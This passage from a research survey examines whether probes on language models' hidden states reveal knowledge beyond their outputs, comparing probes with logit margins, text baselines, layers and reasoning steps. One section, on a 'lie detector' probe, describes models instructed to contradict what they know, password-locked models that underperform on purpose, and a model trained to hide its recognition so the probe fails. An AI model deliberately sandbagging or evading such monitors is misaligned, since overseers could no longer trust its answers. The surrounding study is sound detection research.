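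Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, but barely changed the margin's AUROC (0.880 before and 0.893 after). The examples seem to have mostly corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than improved its logic. A hint in the prompt may do something similar for questions whose answer is missing from a passage.

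The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared in larger models of the same family. The table calculates it before rounding.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a threshold of zero | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
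| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for an unrelated reason. In 113 cases, its reply contained neither YES nor NO. Anyone comparing a probe with written answers would also count these failures as hidden knowledge, although the margin is right on those items about as often as on the rest.

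The threshold also explains why small changes in a prompt can affect accuracy so much. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different wordings, answer words and orders of the options. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. A threshold fitted for one wording worked only partly for another, with accuracies of 63% to 83%, so it has to be fitted again for each prompt.

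A probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, so not all of the signal comes from logic. Most of the invalid conclusions were made by adding or removing a negation, which can make a sentence implausible on its own. The best evidence that the model compares conclusions with premises comes from a small set of invalid conclusions that swap who does what but keep the same words. On these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

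### Wrong threshold, misaligned readout or no signal

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the margin can help explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could recover the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Misaligned readout | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
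| No signal | Low | Low | Nothing that reads the existing states |

Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers and that the margin is the first one. In the first case, valid conclusions might have the state (4, 0) and invalid ones (2, 0). The model outputs YES for both, but a threshold of 3 on the margin separates them. In the second case, the states might be (5, 1) and (5, −1). The margin is 5 for both, so no threshold can separate them, but a probe that reads the second number can. In the third case, valid and invalid conclusions have the same states, so neither method can separate them.

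Real models can have more than one of these problems. Qwen3-0.6B's main problem on the logic task was its threshold, but the probe's advantage of 0.076 suggests that the readout was slightly misaligned too. One failure didn't fit the first case. With the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, so moving the threshold can't fix the problem.

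A second task gives less support to the idea that hidden knowledge is mostly a threshold problem. Qwen3-0.6B read a series of moves on a grid and had to judge a statement about the final position, such as "the ant is at (−3, 2)". Every wrong position was the right one for another item, so the statement alone did not reveal whether it was true. The model again always said YES. For paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to no signal. For paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage on these shorter paths was 0.118, and most of the signal it detected was missing from the margin.

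Other researchers have found clearer cases of misaligned readout. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a model that gives the wrong number when asked to count items, although probes can recover the count almost exactly (R² above 0.99). Those probes read the positions where the items appear, while the model computes its answer at the last token, so the count may never reach that token. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a gap for grammar that remained after the researchers corrected for bias and changed the answer format.

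*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured both problems in models that process audio. Fitting a better decision rule to the same logits gained 0.03 to 0.21, and reading the full hidden state gained a further 0.01 to 0.37. Which gain was larger depended on the model and the task.

### When the text of an answer gives it away

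The YES/NO format lets researchers compare the probe with a single number from the output. When a model writes a longer answer, the text can show whether the answer is right, and a probe may be detecting only features of that text.

Villuri and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the conclusions themselves. They described each answer with ten features of its visible text, such as length, format and completeness. When they first labelled correctness by matching keywords, a classifier using these features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new logical structures, compared with 0.856 for probes on the hidden states. When two other language models labelled the answers more carefully, the text features led by more for the 4B model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under a strict standard and 0.970 against 0.837 under a lenient one.

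A probe that only detects an answer's surface form can look like a correctness probe, even on new problems, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise. Keyword matching made this problem worse, since labels based on an answer's words partly reflect its surface form.

The hidden states may still have held further information, but this kind of experiment can't establish that they did. The result also may not apply to trivia, where right and wrong answers are usually complete names of similar length. The question's text is a separate confound. Kazei found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this confound. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared answers this way and found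 that some signal in the hidden states remained, although features of the question had predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did across different questions.

### Testing whether a model recognises the answer

A prompt or later training can also make a model give a wrong answer instead of the correct one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test for such cases. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

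In the version for language models, the model reads a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal the answer, Dingeto computed a direction:

w = average of (state of the correct option − average state of the wrong options)

For a new question, the option whose hidden state has the highest dot product with w counts as the one the model recognises. The method always compares options for the same question, so the question's difficulty can't produce the result.

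Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. On questions the models could otherwise answer, the test picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions they couldn't answer, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The test also worked on models trained to underperform, including one that shows its abilities only when given a password (93%).

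Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge, here of hazardous topics. If it works, the correct option should no longer stand out. Dingeto tested this on three of the eight models. In Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, compared with 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, two methods reduced it from 85% to 36% and 38%, again close to the level for unknown questions. In zephyr-7b, it remained higher, falling from 91% to 46% and 51%. Low recognition doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, since other researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge with a little further training.

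The direction also influences the model's choices. Adding it at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But the test can fail on a model trained to evade it. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition, and the scores dropped to the level for unknown questions while the model kept its abilities.

The test provides little evidence about facts that a model can never express, because a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly under an honest prompt. It does show that the answer stays readable when something suppresses it. Even then, the output can reveal a good deal. In the password-locked model, output features separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.892 for hidden states and 0.929 for the two together. In a second model, built by other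 researchers, output features did slightly better than hidden states (0.860 versus 0.848), but combining them still helped.

### How far the critique applies to factual recall

Villuri and colleagues argue convincingly that, to show hidden knowledge, a probe should beat the logit margin as well as the model's written answer. If the comparison uses accuracy, the margin should have a fitted threshold. Without these baselines, a probe can get credit for correcting a bias that adjusting the threshold alone would fix. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports supporting evidence from a more natural task. A probe and a model's stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe was better calibrated.

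The evidence that the margin contains nearly everything is narrower, since it comes from synthetic logic problems in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The grid task also partly contradicts it. P(True) ranks answers exactly as its logit margin does, and changing a threshold can't alter a ranking, so this evidence doesn't explain why the probe in Gekhman and colleagues' work ranked answers better. The small size of the models doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the probe's advantage on logic had almost disappeared at 4 billion parameters, while the gap in K was 14% to 57% for models with 7 to 9 billion.

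Still, P(True) may have done badly because Gekhman and colleagues asked the model about one answer at a time. Cao and colleagues found that P(True) improves a lot on trivia when the prompt includes several candidate answers together. Nobody has compared a probe with this stronger version on the same sets of answers.

The gap may be smaller on multiple-choice exams, where the model always sees the alternatives. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the correct option and compared their accuracy with that of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On five knowledge benchmarks, the probes' advantage ranged from −0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, and most differences were close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 points more accurate. Park and colleagues attribute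 the large gaps to a misaligned readout. A wrong threshold could also contribute, because they compared the probes with the option the model chose, without first correcting its logits for bias. For instance, Llama chose "undetermined" on 13% to 27% of the questions about age stereotypes and religion, although that was the right answer to about half of them.

Models seem to store many facts that they fail to produce when asked, and researchers can show this without looking at hidden states. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article's text up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. These definitions make some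 gap likely, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, while recall requires correct answers to four differently worded questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse.

A model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. By reasoning before answering, models optimised for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge probes find may consist of facts like these, which a different prompt could bring out. If so, Gekhman and colleagues' probe detected knowledge that the output probabilities for one prompt didn't show, but that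 the model could express in another context.

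## How early the signal appears across layers and reasoning steps

A signal can be early in the network, meaning a probe can read it after only a few layers, or early in the text, meaning a probe can read it before the model has written much of its reasoning. This section treats the two separately because a probe on the last layer at the end of the question is late in the network but early in the text.

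### Where in the network each signal peaks

The table shows the layers where probes for several signals worked best. The first row comes from *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), which used maths questions with no possible answer, such as division by zero.

| Signal | Model | Best layer | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question has no answer | Qwen-7B | 17 to 19 | *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* |
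| Known or unknown name | Gemma 2 2B | Levels off around 9 of 26 | Ferrando and colleagues |
| In-advance correctness | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| In-advance correctness | Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| In-advance correctness | Qwen3-1.7B | 18 of 28 | Kazei |
| Upcoming refusal | Qwen3-1.7B | 28 of 28 | Kazei |
| Upcoming refusal | Gemma 2 2B | 19 of 26 | Kazei |

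The best layer is often only slightly better than many others. For correctness in Qwen3-1.7B, every layer from 10 to 28 came within one standard deviation of the peak. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the AUROC was low in early layers and levelled off around the midpoint in all six of their models. So although the peak at layer 76 in Llama 3.3 70B seems to break the middle-layer pattern, it doesn't mean that the signal appeared late.

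The signal often appears in the middle layers because a probe at the end of a question depends on what attention has gathered from the earlier tokens, and the first layers have gathered little. Harder checks also seem to need more layers, since *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports that the signal tends to peak earlier for divisions by zero than for questions that take several steps to check.

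The last layers prepare the next token, which can make other information harder to read. In Qwen-7B, the AUROC for detecting unanswerable maths questions fell from 0.963 in the middle to 0.845 at the last layer. The AUROC stayed close to its peak in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as we might expect when each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detection of false answers peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma 3 4B, and was worse at the end in both models.

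A peak in the middle layers isn't specific to self-knowledge. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many more tokens the model would write. Their error fell mostly in the middle third of the network, then levelled off at about 80 tokens. Any property that depends on the whole prompt would probably show a similar curve.

### Why a refusal probe can peak at the last layer

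The hidden state at the last layer is one step from the logits, so it's the natural place to find the word the model is about to write. To check whether the refusal probe was detecting such a word, Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer as if it were a hidden state. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

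Adding the direction confirmed this. When the added vector was nearly as large as the hidden state, 97% of previously wrong answers opened with refusal wording, but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without editing its hidden states, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The late peak therefore seems to show where the model settles on its opening word, which may be well after the layers where it represents an unfamiliar question.

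### The same layer, run four times

In an ordinary model, a later layer has different weights from an earlier one and also receives a more processed input, so comparing layers mixes the two effects. Looped models separate them by running the same layers several times on each token, which changes the input but keeps the weights the same. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times.

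Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers to a question, where chance is 0.28. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.40 on the first loop, 0.56 on the second and 0.63 on the third. The third-loop accuracy matched that of probes on the last layers. Layer 8 uses the same weights on every loop, so the improvement must come from the extra processing. Some of the first-loop accuracy may not reflect a real signal, because probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.33 to 0.42.

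The probe direction changed little between loops. At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth loop worked about as well on the first loop as one trained on the first. The simplest explanation is that the first loop already contains the same signal in a weaker form. But these probes were applied to complete answers, so the results don't show when a forecast becomes possible.

### Judging answers in the middle of reasoning

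Models trained to reason at length often write down an answer, check it and try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these intermediate answers to test whether a probe can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones as the model reasons.

The researchers split each reasoning trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk, if there was one, and graded it. They merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one, so every chunk had one label. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at each chunk's last token. The probe could be a small neural network, but the search for good settings often selected a linear one.

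The table gives the AUROC for a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B. AIME contains hard competition problems and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on maths did poorly on logic puzzles. When trained and tested on the same dataset, probes for all six models had calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.14. Probes trained on the other datasets had errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME, so their scores would need recalibrating to be used as probabilities.

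A well-calibrated probe can be used to stop reasoning early. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning on MATH as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85 of being correct. This saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers saved a similar share of tokens but was about five points less accurate.

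These probes all judge an answer that is already in the text. To test whether probes could also predict if an answer would be correct before it appeared, the researchers probed the end of every paragraph within a chunk, using the correctness of the next answer as the label. Accuracy rose steeply over the first tenth of the chunk, changed little in the middle and rose again in the last tenth, to a peak of 79%. It was 14% lower than the peak a tenth of the way through and 10% lower at the halfway point.

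About 77% of this model's answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be more accurate than the probe at most positions. AUROC also rose towards the answer, which is better evidence of a real improvement. But a chunk often starts just after the model has given an earlier answer, and the model may check that answer and reach it again. Even a probe near the start of a chunk could therefore be predicting whether an answer the model has already written is correct.

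### A forecast after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) avoided this problem by probing the start of the reasoning. The main model was Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, tested on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After four reasoning tokens, a logistic regression on the last layer predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the final answer would be right.

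Using equal numbers of easy and hard problems doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 73% of its correct answers were therefore to easy problems, and 82% of its wrong answers were to hard ones. A predictor that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of

(0.73 + 0.82) / 2 ≈ 0.77

The probe scored 0.77 within the group of easy problems and 0.72 within the hard group. This is better evidence of a signal beyond difficulty, though each group still combines two of the dataset's five difficulty levels. The model also can't do real work on the problem in four tokens, so the probe is probably detecting something about the question rather than how the reasoning is going.

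The length limit is a bigger concern. David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 were still unfinished. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) found that the smaller Qwen3-4B gets about 97% of MATH problems right by majority vote when allowed far more tokens, using nearly 7,000 per problem on average. Many of the answers marked wrong in David's data may just be incomplete. If so, the probe could do well by predicting how long the reasoning will be, and *How Much is Left?* shows that hidden states contain that information.

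Kirin ran into the same problem on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of the looped model's answers counted as correct, while 94% of the answers it completed under a 448-token limit were correct.

The AUROC in David's experiment fell for prefixes longer than 256 tokens because the model had already finished most of the easy problems by then, and the hard ones that remained were more difficult to separate. Performance stayed roughly constant within the easy and hard groups, so the drop doesn't mean that the signal faded.

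### Forty-eight tokens with no answer stated

Kirin's main experiment was designed to control for answers already in the text and for differences in difficulty. The questions are synthetic logic problems. Each gives a few facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The looped model answered each question four times, with some randomness in the sampling.

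In an earlier version of the test, Kirin probed everything up to the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". A later check showed that 56% of the responses stated the correct conclusion before that line. For the new test, Kirin wrote a program to detect stated answers and chose the longest cutoff, 48 tokens, at which at least 75% of the training responses hadn't yet stated one. Kirin finalized the program and the rule for choosing the cutoff before generating any data.

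The probe used three layers on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and those 48 tokens. The baseline used the average and lowest log-probability of the same tokens. On the first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and the baseline 0.515.

Proof depth (the number of rules the model must apply) and prompt length alone gave 0.686. Kirin had run that check after seeing the main result, so it then tested this properly on a second set of 1,164 questions, all from the two hardest levels. The new baseline added six features of each question, including proof depth, length and which option was correct.

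| Question set | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Second | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 |

Combining the hidden states with the full baseline gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109). Whether that interval included zero depended on an arbitrary detail of how the software split the questions. The hidden states may therefore add a little to what can be predicted from the question, but this comparison doesn't confirm it.

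### Two attempts at the same question

A probe can raise its AUROC across questions by recognising which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers ten questions four times each. It always gets the five easy ones right and gets the five hard ones right half the time. A probe that outputs only "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of 0.83, because two-thirds of the correct answers are to easy questions and all of the wrong ones are to hard questions. But the probe would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score, so it would do no better than chance at telling them apart.

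Comparing attempts at the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues' measure K does, is therefore a much stronger test of whether the probe picks up information about a particular attempt. It controls for every property of the question, including unmeasured ones, so any difference the probe detects must come from the tokens the model has written. However, it can only use questions with both right and wrong answers, which leaves fewer examples and excludes questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

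In Kirin's second set, 43 held-out questions provided 73 such pairs. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. This is good evidence that the first 48 tokens contain a signal about the attempt itself.

However, the signal they contain may be quite simple. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the answer usually came sooner in the wrong attempt than in the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened and only 52% of the rest. The probe may mostly be detecting that the model is about to answer too soon, which would be useful but narrower than judging the reasoning. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating on new data.

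The signal is also visible in the text. A word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the text, also did about as well as the probe.

The result also hasn't held up elsewhere so far. The probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on a related looped model. Both intervals include chance, but neither test was large enough to rule out a modest effect.

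### Before and after the model asks a question

Text that the model writes for another purpose can also make correctness easier to predict. Luo, Dahan and Zhu paused a model partway through a maths problem and had it write a question about its own reasoning for a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. They recorded the last layer's hidden state before and after the model wrote the question, but before the teacher replied. A small neural network then predicted from these states how often the model would reach the right answer.

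The two states together predicted success better than either state alone. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, the final predictor explained 80%, 80% and 55% of the variation in success on validation data. An earlier version that used only the state before the question explained 60%, 58% and 0%. The second state accounts for only part of that gain, because the earlier version also had to predict a second quantity and had much less training data. For the largest model, it had 39 training examples, compared with 556 for the final predictor.

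The predictions were weaker on the benchmarks, where their rank correlation with correctness was 0.24 to 0.33 for the three Qwen3 models. As with the looped model, a classifier that reads the question's text might do as well.

Knowing that an attempt was likely to fail did little to help fix it. The researchers used the predictor and a separate model that grades reasoning steps to decide when the teacher should answer a question and the model should rewrite a step. The model had originally got about half of the selected cases wrong. The questions helped when it had been consistently wrong but did harm when it had been consistently right, and overall accuracy in the selected cases rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

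### A settled answer or the next word

A probe trained to predict a model's answer can succeed before the model has decided, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A model that weighs several candidates writes their names as it goes, and just before a name appears, the hidden state must contain what the model needs to write it. If that name is also the final answer, the probe can succeed for this reason alone. This is a simpler explanation of early success than the one some researchers give, which is that the model has already decided.

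They separated the two possibilities with synthetic puzzles in which the model discusses a wrong candidate before it names the right one. At the token just before the wrong candidate's name, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%. Chance was 23.4% for the next name and 18.6% for the final answer, so they measured the gap as

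(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. It fell back to 39% two tokens after the answer. Reading from an earlier layer doesn't avoid this problem, because the name the model would write next was already readable at layer 20 of 32 with 91% accuracy.

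The researchers also swapped hidden states within the same reasoning trace, replacing the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%. The next name can therefore be separated from the final answer in the model's behaviour as well as in the probe results, though this test was exploratory.

The same concern applies to probes for correctness. Zhang and colleagues found a late rise in the last tenth of each chunk, as we would expect if the probe is partly detecting the answer about to appear. A rise much earlier in the reasoning is harder to explain this way.

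Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions. Probes beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the model's final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option it would mention. They could also predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the truth.

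The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the type of probe and the positions it reads, so it isn't clear which difference reverses the result. The researchers tried to find out by testing both models on both tasks, but their probes for the next name didn't train reliably on the synthetic puzzles.

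## Whether probes read the model or only the question

A model computes the hidden state at the end of a question from the question's text, so the state contains information about the topic, the length and any dates. If the model's wrong answers cluster on certain topics or years, a probe can predict them from those features alone. These predictions may still be useful, but anyone could make them by reading the question, and they aren't evidence about what the model knows.

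Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline tests whether the probe uses more than the wording of the question. Results so far have varied a lot. Probes easily beat word frequencies at detecting when a passage lacked the answer, but on trivia, text embeddings usually predicted correctness better than a correctness direction in the model's activations.

### What the wording gives away

Dates are the simplest confound. Suppose a test has 400 easy questions about old facts, of which the model answers 90% correctly, and 400 questions about events after its training ended, of which it answers 5% correctly. A rule that predicts "correct" for every old question and "wrong" for every recent one would be right 92.5% of the time. This rule uses only the year, which can appear in the question itself, as in "Which Taylor Swift album was released on April 19, 2024?"

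Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several other shortcuts. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B gets most questions right in some topics and most wrong in others, so a probe that recognises the topic can often predict whether the answer will be right. The form of the question is another clue, because a guess between two options is right half the time. A probe can also learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, a grader will mark "mathematics" as wrong.

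Seo and colleagues measured the combined effect using a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to hold many facts. They trained a small neural network to predict LLaMA's errors from the encoder's embeddings of the questions. Without access to LLaMA's hidden states, the network reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. They then trained a similar network on those hidden states, compared the two, and repeated the comparison after removing a shortcut. The gaps in the table were calculated from unrounded scores.

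| Dataset | Shortcut removed | Hidden states | Question encoder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | None | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | Topics shared by training and test | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | None | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA | Two-option questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | None | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain (long answers) | Topics shared by training and test | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

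Seo and colleagues conclude that predictors make more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are gone, because the gap between hidden states and the question-only baseline widens on ParaRel and HotpotQA. But a baseline of 0.826 leaves little room for a gap. On ParaRel, the hidden states closed 35% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score before the shortcuts were removed, and 30% after. On Explain, that share fell from 50% to 17%. The hidden states add something in every row, though a stronger model that reads only the question might achieve some of the same gain.

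### A benchmark with old facts that the model gets wrong

To separate these influences, Kazei built ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 ask about well-known facts from before the model's training cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 about later events.

The obscure questions are important to the design because with them, an old date no longer implies a right answer. The facts were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong. When asked who directed the 1993 film *Three Colors: Blue*, for example, Qwen3-1.7B named Jean-Pierre Jeunet instead of Krzysztof Kieślowski. It answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the later ones. It refused 147 questions, all about later events.

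Kazei compared each probe with four baselines that had no access to hidden states:

- Word frequencies, counting single words and pairs of words.
- Surface features such as length, the year mentioned, and the number of digits and capitalised words.
- The surface features plus the domain, such as cinema.
- All of these features plus the category (well-known, obscure or later), which amounts to a person's estimate of the difficulty.

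The last two build on the surface features, not the word counts. The margin is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the strongest baseline's accuracy.

| What the probe predicts (Qwen3-1.7B) | Always guessing the common label | Strongest text baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
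| Correct answer, obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Question is about a later event | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, later events only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The correctness probe's margin is 12.4 points going by only the first and third columns of figures, but most of that disappears against the text baselines. The category label is a demanding baseline, because the person who assigned it knew how old and how famous each fact was, but even without it the margin would be only 4.5 points. When Kazei resampled the questions so that half the answers were correct, the average margin was 4.3 points. Some of the signal is probably real, since shuffled labels gave a margin of about 0.6 in a related check.

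The refusal probe's larger lead over word frequencies depends on which model grades the answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies as correct, refused or wrong. A Gemini model with web search gave the same grade to 87% of them and was stricter overall. Switching to Gemini's grades lowered the refusal probe's lead from 7.7 to 3.9 points and raised the correctness probe's lead from 6.0 to 9.8, which reverses their order. An automated audit of 400 questions about later events also flagged 22 with a false premise or a wrong answer in the answer key, and another 43 as ambiguous. I'd therefore put less weight on the contrast between the two probes than the table suggests.

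### Why a refusal has to show up in the hidden state

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect a refusal signal. When a model always picks the most probable token, its reply starts with "As" only if that token has the highest logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden state h, so for any other opening word v,

z(As) − z(v) = (u(As) − u(v))·h > 0

where u holds the output weights for a token. Some weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers must therefore separate replies that open with "As" from replies that open with v. If refusals and answers start with different words, the last layer has to contain the difference.

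An answer is correct when it matches the facts, and a model can produce a wrong name by the same steps that produce a right one. The model may represent how reliable its answer is, but it can write the answer without doing so.

A successful refusal probe is less impressive for the same reason. As the layer results suggested, Qwen's probe largely detects the opening of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei also examined the direction with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that promotes versions of "as". This feature was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers. Adding it at about half the size of the hidden state made all 30 wrong answers in the test begin with a refusal opening. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, only features for topics such as awards. However, the autoencoder captured only half of the variation in these states, so it could have missed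 such a feature.

Other interventions give little evidence that the model has correct answers it isn't giving. Pushing refusals the other way turned 77% of them into wrong answers. At the largest strength, pushing wrong answers along the correctness direction made 17% of them correct, but pushing them in the opposite direction also made 17% correct. We wouldn't expect this if the direction controlled whether the model gets the fact right.

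### Which models answer by default

Kazei ran the same questions through two other small models, and they behaved very differently after the cutoff.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals among failures after the cutoff | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |
| Margin of correctness probe | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
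| Margin of refusal probe | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |

Llama refuses so often that always guessing "refusal" is 91.9% accurate, which leaves the probe little room to improve. Its small refusal margin therefore doesn't mean that its hidden states lack the signal. Gemma refuses about half the time, and the text baselines predict its choice poorly, so the probe has more room to improve on them.

Kazei interprets Qwen as trying to answer by default and refusing when a date triggers a refusal. Earlier work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku found the opposite arrangement, in which recognising a name suppresses a default refusal. Kazei groups Llama with these two models, but only on the evidence of its frequent refusals. Nobody traced the mechanism in Llama as Anthropic's researchers did in Claude.

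### The larger correctness signal in Llama

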